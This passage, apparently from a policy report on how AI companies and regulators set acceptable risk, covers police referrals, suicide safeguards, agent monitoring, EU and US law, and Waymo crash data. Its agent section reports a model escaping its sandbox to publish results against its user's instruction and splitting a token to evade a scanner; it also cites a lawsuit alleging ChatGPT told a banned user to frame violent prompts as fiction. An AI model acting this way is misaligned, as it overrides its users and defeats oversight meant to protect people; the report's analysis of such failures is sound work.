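| Automated flag | Signs of harmful activity or a breach of OpenAI's rules | Trained staff review the conversation |
| Human review | The reviewer's reading of the conversation and of the user's behaviour over time | The reviewer dismisses the case, acts on a breach or passes the case on |
| Ban | A serious breach, such as using ChatGPT to plan violence | OpenAI closes the account and any others the user has, and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal |
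| Deeper investigation | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with outside experts for difficult cases |
| Call to the police | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police |

None of these triggers is stated as a number. OpenAI does not give the score at which its systems flag a conversation or the structured criteria staff apply, so outsiders cannot check whether staff applied those criteria correctly.

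Human review can also undo a correct flag. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated a man's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, though it contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Police later arrested him on four felony counts, including bomb threats. If her account is right, the reviewers made the same kind of error as Claude Code's auto mode does when its second stage allows a harmful action that the first stage flagged.

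Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports concerned threats that users had made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threats. Brinsa objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company has published no threshold for such reports. A company can reasonably be quick to report threats to its own employees, since it knows who they are and has a duty to protect them, but a stranger whom a user threatens has nobody inside the company to push for a police report.

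### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then attacked a secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025 she had described scenarios of gun violence, which an automated system flagged. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises.

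NDTV reports that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in June. The automated system had detected the danger and people had read the messages, but managers applied the threshold in a way that kept the information inside the company.

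The word "imminent" fits a case like this poorly. In June the attack was eight months away, so the risk, however real, was not imminent on a literal reading. A ban also stops the company from seeing what a user does just when it has become worried about them, so its staff would probably not notice if the risk later became imminent.

OpenAI had a second chance to intervene because she opened another account. It has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. An amended complaint filed on 8 December by survivors, victims' relatives and the province quotes from the chats. It alleges that she told ChatGPT her old account had been closed for violent content, and that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI's own investigations team had urged the company to report the first account. EconoTimes'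 *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company rejected two such recommendations. No court has ruled on these claims.

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia argues a single phone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, because the police would have had to find the shooter, take the warning seriously and do something that still mattered eight months later. Finding her may have been the easiest of these, since the complaint says she had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI, which wants the cases tried in Canada, has told the court that they also involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. They do, but those institutions could not act on messages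 they had never seen.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now applies its threshold more flexibly. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can treat the risk as imminent. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

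Her letter says the company began this revision "several months" before 26 February, which probably puts it before the shooting. But it doesn't mention anyone reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule. That would have been a simple precaution, particularly for a case that a dozen employees had already argued about. A company that lowers its threshold has in effect decided that some of its past decisions were wrong, and it still has the records of the most recent ones.

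*OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations in which someone is fixated on hurting others. These measures let ChatGPT respond before a reviewer decides what to do. But a person whose chat is ended can start another or go elsewhere, so a reviewer must still decide whether to call the police.

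In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, outsiders cannot tell how far the looser criteria have changed what staff do. The total also does not show how many cases reviewers considered, or how many of the referred cases the police thought dangerous.

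OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation between January and June 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but not the number of the company's own referrals over violence. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), a Community Safety Report is due in 2027, and it could include that number.

### How low should the threshold be?

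In some cases, almost any rule would have staff step in. In 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He said he would wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her if she refused to take him back. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, the automated system flagged the chats, reviewers read them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest. The analyst pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had owned no guns (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026), so it is impossible to say whether the referral saved a life. But he had named a victim, a method, a place and a date, and he was harassing the woman by phone at the time.

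The main reason to want a lower threshold for reporting is that few people who are thinking about violence will be so specific. The company may be the only one that knows of the danger. A mistaken report may lead to a frightening visit for a harmless person, but people may die if the company fails to report a dangerous one.

The argument against a looser rule for reporting users to the police depends on how many flagged users are harmless. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a month, and ten of those users will go on to attack somebody. A strict rule might report 50 users, including four future attackers, while a looser rule might report 1,000, including eight. The looser rule identifies four more attackers, but it also reports 946 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or nearly 240 for each extra attacker.

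Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. A phone call or a visit from a mental-health team might be a small burden on 240 people, but armed officers at the door of someone in a crisis could cause the kind of death the report was meant to prevent. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes OpenAI as saying that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Edelson, a law firm on the other side of the dispute, does not find the point persuasive. Futurism raises two further problems. OpenAI would need to know where a user is, and a malicious person could impersonate someone and type threats to send armed police to that person's home.

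A lower threshold might also make ChatGPT less useful as a warning system. People who know that staff may read and report their messages may keep violent thoughts to themselves, including people who could have been talked out of them. Huxiu compares this with the Tarasoff case in California, which established in the 1970s that therapists can have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens. Therapists faced the same objection, but they know their patients, usually have years of training and see a few dozen people a week, whereas an OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* raises the wider worry of surveillance by companies as well as governments.

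The Tumbler Ridge case is good evidence for the change OpenAI made, because a rule that requires a target, a means and a time will miss people who don't disclose all three. It is much weaker evidence for reporting everyone who writes about gun violence, because the public knows about the one user who attacked a school and nothing about the others whose chats looked similar. OpenAI could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many users it banned for violence without reporting them, and how many of those later turned out to have hurt someone. It could also ask the police what they found after each referral. A regulator could then begin to estimate how much harm moving the threshold would cause and prevent.

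### When the user is the person at risk

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from violent ones. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It trains ChatGPT not to help with self-harm, and to offer local crisis lines, encourage the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, tell them to seek emergency help.

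In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The model responded as intended in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

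OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, so the remaining 9 per cent does not mean that ChatGPT failed 108,000 suicidal people a week. But even a 1 per cent failure rate among those 1.2 million would affect 12,000 people a week. Staff could not read all the conversations, because at ten minutes per person that would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. So no one at OpenAI will see what most of these users wrote, and ChatGPT's reply is their main safeguard.

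Newer models seem to reply better. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on simulated conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These tests are deliberately difficult too, so they cannot show how many people still get a harmful answer.

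OpenAI alerts people outside the company in a few situations. Parents with an account linked to their teenager's may receive a message if both the automated system and trained reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. The message contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the chats. In September 2025 Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI has since introduced an optional "Trusted Contact" for adults, whom the user chooses in advance to receive alerts, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Scans ChatGPT Conversations and Reports Threats to Law Enforcement*.

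Both kinds of alert work only if someone has set them up. Teenagers who hide their accounts from their parents and isolated adults with nobody to name as a contact get less protection, and they may be among those most at risk. Edelson says OpenAI's systems flagged messages about self-harm from Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that no one intervened. OpenAI introduced its parental controls that autumn.

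There is a reasonable case for not contacting the police about adult users. Many people tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if a message could lead to a police visit. The data policy that OpenAI (2026) put into force in January still allows the company to answer a government request if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. That wording does not exclude danger to the user. If a user's sister calls the police and they ask OpenAI for help, the company can give them information that it would not have volunteered.

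### Who can stop an agent?

Agents create a different problem for staff because they may be well into a dangerous sequence of actions before anyone looks, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its internal monitoring of Astra now sends an urgent message to staff who can halt the task. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

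OpenAI had already learned from another model how much ordinary testing can miss. This model was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of employees used the model, it often kept looking for a way around restrictions that usually made earlier models stop.

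In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it to set new records. Nothing of value seems to have been lost, but the case shows that staff can't always undo a disclosure by reacting quickly.

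In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. A reviewer who approved each step separately might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

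One of the "low-severity" misses deserves a harsher rating. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm only because it happened to time out before it ran. A company that rates near misses by their outcome will underestimate its residual risk, because the same command may well run next time. Aviation investigators treat a near collision as a serious event even when both aircraft land safely.

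Monitoring systems also differ in who answers the alert. The monitor for the long-running model pauses the session and prompts the employee using it to review what happened. That employee can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This person knows the task best but also wants it finished, and people who approve agents' actions tend to say yes. Astra's internal monitor alerts staff who can stop the work. If they are independent of the project, they have less reason to dismiss the alert, though they may need longer to understand what the agent was doing.

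Staff have much more time to stop some actions than others. The long-running model needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so an engineer paged after ten minutes could have stopped it. A command that kills every process takes effect almost at once, so a page would reach the engineer only after the damage was done. OpenAI has not published how quickly its staff respond or how often the monitor alerts them at night.

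## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act and the main American laws on advanced AI require companies to decide what risk is acceptable and to record or publish their reasoning. None of them limits how much harm a system may do. The EU also requires that people be able to oversee certain systems. The rules differ most in whether anyone outside the company can reject its decision.

### Who judges the risk under the AI Act?

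The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, migration control or biometric identification. Others are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a coding agent that could delete a company's database generally is not. Most agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for everyday work fall outside these rules unless somebody adapts them for a listed use.

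The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the current text on residual risk. The provider (the company that develops the system) must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this or how much risk is acceptable. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, it also certifies its own compliance.

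The provider has less freedom in how it reduces the risk. It must design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) the information they need. It therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could feasibly change the design. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and effects on children, and update its assessment with data from real use.

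The testing rule in Article 9 of the EU AI Act is the closest the article comes to a numerical limit. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Suppose two companies each test a recruitment tool on 2,000 qualified applicants. The first has set a limit of 5 per cent wrongly rejected, and its tool rejects 80 people (4 per cent). The second has set a limit of 15 per cent, and its tool rejects 280 (14 per cent). Both tools pass, and the second company's limit breaks the rule only if a regulator or court decides that 15 per cent was not appropriate for recruitment. The company would also have broken the rule if it had chosen that limit after seeing the result.

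The provider may also lack the evidence it needs to judge the risk. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's developer has much of the technical information. Punzi and colleagues warn that this gap makes compliance hard to demonstrate and may also prevent the recruiters using the system from overseeing it properly.

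### What must the person in charge be able to do?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is partly meant to deal with risks that remain after the other safeguards. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Here is what they might mean for a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

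| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Notice that every CV in an unusual layout gets a low score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score may tempt her to stop reading the CV |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 is a rank, not a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well |
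| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Interview somebody the software ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the software before it emails any rejections |

These are close to the conditions for effective oversight that Passi and Singh and Gaube and colleagues reached in their research.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A recruiter who watches the software and can stop it may be enough, so the Act allows a human on the loop for most high-risk uses. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

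The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, given how many harmful actions people approve in experiments. A provider could teach every recruiter about automation bias and still not know how many bad rankings the recruiters catch. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not explicitly require anyone to measure the actual rate.

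The law's strictest requirement for human involvement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches a year and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. One reviewer would let 100 through, while two reviewers whose errors were independent would let through only 10. But if the second reviewer also wrongly confirmed half of the first reviewer's errors, for example because the photographs were blurred, 50 would get through.

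The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so some of the people with the most to lose may have their match checked by only one person.

### The new dates, and a ban that allows some failures

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 9 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

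If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 9 for some time, but the exemption may not last because AI products change so often.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that affects overseers. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

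The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), from 2 December 2026 the Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider can therefore comply even if its safeguards sometimes fail, and the law sets no maximum failure rate.

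### What the Code of Practice adds for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

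The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, shows that the Code is more demanding than Article 9 about how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to make that decision and why the method is sound. It must also include a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later or somebody gets round the safeguards.

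The company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, strengthening the safeguards and assessing the risk again. Before release, it must write a report that justifies going ahead, explains how it decided and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The EU's AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The Office could therefore have much more to examine than the public, which got only a summary of OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards.

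The Code also covers who is responsible for risk. A company can meet this part by having a board committee oversee risk management, while the executives who run research or products manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and must not run the business that creates the risk. An auditor or similar person checks that the arrangement works. This sensibly separates the people who want to release a model from those who judge its dangers, but the Code does not require the chief risk officer to have a veto.

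The Code does not require a numerical limit either. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may express the result in words such as "moderate". The tiers must depend on capabilities and may also use risk estimates, so a company can comply using capability thresholds alone.

### How OpenAI words its duties

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these rules and California's. It applies alongside the company's Preparedness Framework but covers less extreme harm. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties.

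The document follows the Code's sequence closely. OpenAI estimates the risk, compares the model with a set of tiers, adds a safety margin and considers what risk remains. OpenAI may deploy the model if that risk is within "acceptable risk levels". Otherwise, it does not deploy unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework never defines the acceptable level, so the rule is circular and amounts to rejecting unacceptable risks.

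OpenAI builds in a safety margin by treating the abilities it measures in a test as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that the model has done so, as it did with Astra in August 2026.

The version of the framework online in May 2026 does not fully fit the Code in two places. It has three tiers for hacking ability, and the description of the top tier closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. Astra therefore seems to belong in the top tier, but the Code calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI would need to add a fourth, which would be useful because the company would have to say what further rise in hacking ability should trigger stronger safeguards. The framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code requires.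 OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release.

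### California, New York and the White House

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

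These numbers define how bad an outcome must be for the law to cover it, but they set no limit on how likely it can be. A developer that put the chance of a 51-death incident at one in 100 would have the same basic duties as one that put it at one in a million. The definition also leaves out harm spread over many small incidents. The Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, with 35 victims, would fall below the threshold no matter how large a part ChatGPT had played.

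The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet this description. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, capability thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

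California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but its definition is much narrower than the Code's. The deadlines run from when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition of a catastrophe |
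| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days, if it is a catastrophe or if unauthorised access to the model's weights leads to injury or death |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, unauthorised access to the weights or a catastrophe |
| Model deceives its developer to get round controls, materially raising catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days, unless a test was designed to elicit the behaviour |
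| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the definitions matter. It looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would give OpenAI five days to report it. It is less clear whether the break-in would be reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in a hacking test, though not one designed to make them escape.

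New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. As amended, it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have let the state challenge a company's judgement directly. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

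New York kept one potentially important difference by giving its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules as well as enforce the law. The department could therefore make the duties more specific without new legislation.

At federal level, several companies made voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

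The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might be expected to check, which may not matter if their first reviews come later. A minimum standard for controls would also be new for the American industry, though it might specify only which teams, tests and records a company must have, and let the company decide how much harm is acceptable.

### Why NIST and ISO leave the level open

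Lawmakers often rely on technical standards for the details that a statute leaves out. California requires each developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. OpenAI says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard inform its approach, but neither document sets an acceptable level of risk.

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. In its voluntary framework, NIST asks organisations to determine and document their tolerance, and to document the residual risks to customers and users. NIST does not set a level of tolerance because the right level depends on the use, the organisation's priorities and resources, and social norms that change over time. For example, no single error rate would suit both film recommendation and cancer diagnosis, even if they used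 similar software.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. To meet the standard, an organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and designated managers must approve the residual risks. A certificate is evidence that a company has such criteria and follows a process for applying them, but two certified companies could still accept very different rates of harm from the same product.

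Standards committees have a good reason for this restraint. They can say how to test a brake, but how many injuries society should accept in return for cheaper services is partly a political question, and technical experts have no mandate to answer it. Legislators have not answered it either. California's law refers developers to the standards, which leave the decision to the developer.

The EU may eventually get more specific standards. The Act presumes that providers who follow officially recognised European standards comply with the matching legal requirements, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the delay in preparing those standards as one reason for the new dates. If the standards include error rates for particular uses, such as recruitment, outsiders could check whether a system is acceptable, but if they only describe a process, providers will still decide for themselves what is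 acceptable.

### Do these rules constrain anyone?

One criticism of California's law is that a company writes the rules it must follow. The company can change an inconvenient framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break. In February 2026, soon after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law was one of them, but a company in its position now has a legal reason to be cautious about strict commitments.

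California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be 15 times as much for the same company.

Yet a duty to follow one's own policy is a change from a voluntary promise. Brookings describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into concrete duties with penalties. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that skipped a test it had promised, or described weak safeguards as strong, would risk a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. These rules should work best against carelessness and dishonesty,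 and do much less about a company that openly accepts a high risk and follows its procedures.

Rules about process can also make companies safer indirectly. A team that must write down why a risk is acceptable may find that it cannot, and an executive who must sign the document may ask harder questions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted, in the month the Code was published, that it would probably shift developers towards safer practices. Companies have since published more about their decisions, but the law's effect is hard to separate from the effects of public pressure and the incidents of 2026.

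Legislators also had reasons not to set a numerical limit. Estimates of catastrophic risk vary so widely that whether a company met the limit would depend mostly on which assumptions it chose, and tests of AI models soon go out of date. These arguments are much weaker for frequent, countable failures such as wrongly rejected job applicants, where a regulator could set a limit for each use and check compliance from records.

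Britain's ALARP standard shows that a rule without a number can still constrain companies, because an inspector can tell an employer that its precautions are inadequate, and a court can agree. A rule's force therefore depends on whether somebody outside the company can reject its judgement, and the EU and California differ sharply on this. Suppose OpenAI fully followed its framework when it released Astra, but an official still thought the remaining risk too high. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking its framework or making a misleading statement, but not for having a framework that allows too much risk.

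The European Commission could go further, with powers over general-purpose models that include demanding information and ordering recalls. Those powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to require changes even to a system that complies with the Act if they find that it still endangers people. This power is closer to a British safety inspector's, but an authority must first notice the problem and have experts who can challenge the company's experts.

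Staffing may therefore matter as much as the wording of the law. When the Code's lead drafters finished their work in July 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, hire faster and pay enough to compete for experts. An official needs time and technical skill to find the weak step in the reasoning of a long, unredacted report about a model that is already on sale. With 15 such reports and updates at least every six months for the most capable models, the unit could face 30 or more a year.

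## How do makers of driverless cars and medical AI set these limits?

People drove cars and renewed prescriptions long before AI did, so there is a human record to compare the AI with. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same cities. Utah let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI, on condition that doctors checked the AI's early decisions.

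### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a principle that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) traces to the car industry's existing safety standards. The phrase implies that some risk will remain but doesn't specify how much is unreasonable.

Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and tests every new version of its software or hardware against those criteria before release. The results go into a safety case, similar to those Google DeepMind requires for its models. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a further check on whether the criteria are complete and the argument in the safety case is credible.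 After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars perform as well as expected at approval.

On its safety pages, Waymo explains this method but gives no numerical pass marks, so outsiders can't check whether a release met them, though they can count the crashes afterwards.

### What the crash data show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. US rules require the company to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury. Waymo compares these reports with police records and mileage for human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

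| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo shows its intervals only as error bars, but readers can calculate them from the number of crashes. The first row represents about three crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even at the top of the interval, about nine crashes, Waymo's rate would be 85 per cent lower than the human rate.

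The intervals account only for chance, not for problems with the human rates. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The comparison leaves out motorways and does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo does the analysis itself but publishes the data, and a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

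It is too early to compare deaths. If human drivers in these cities have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have about a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without a fatal crash.

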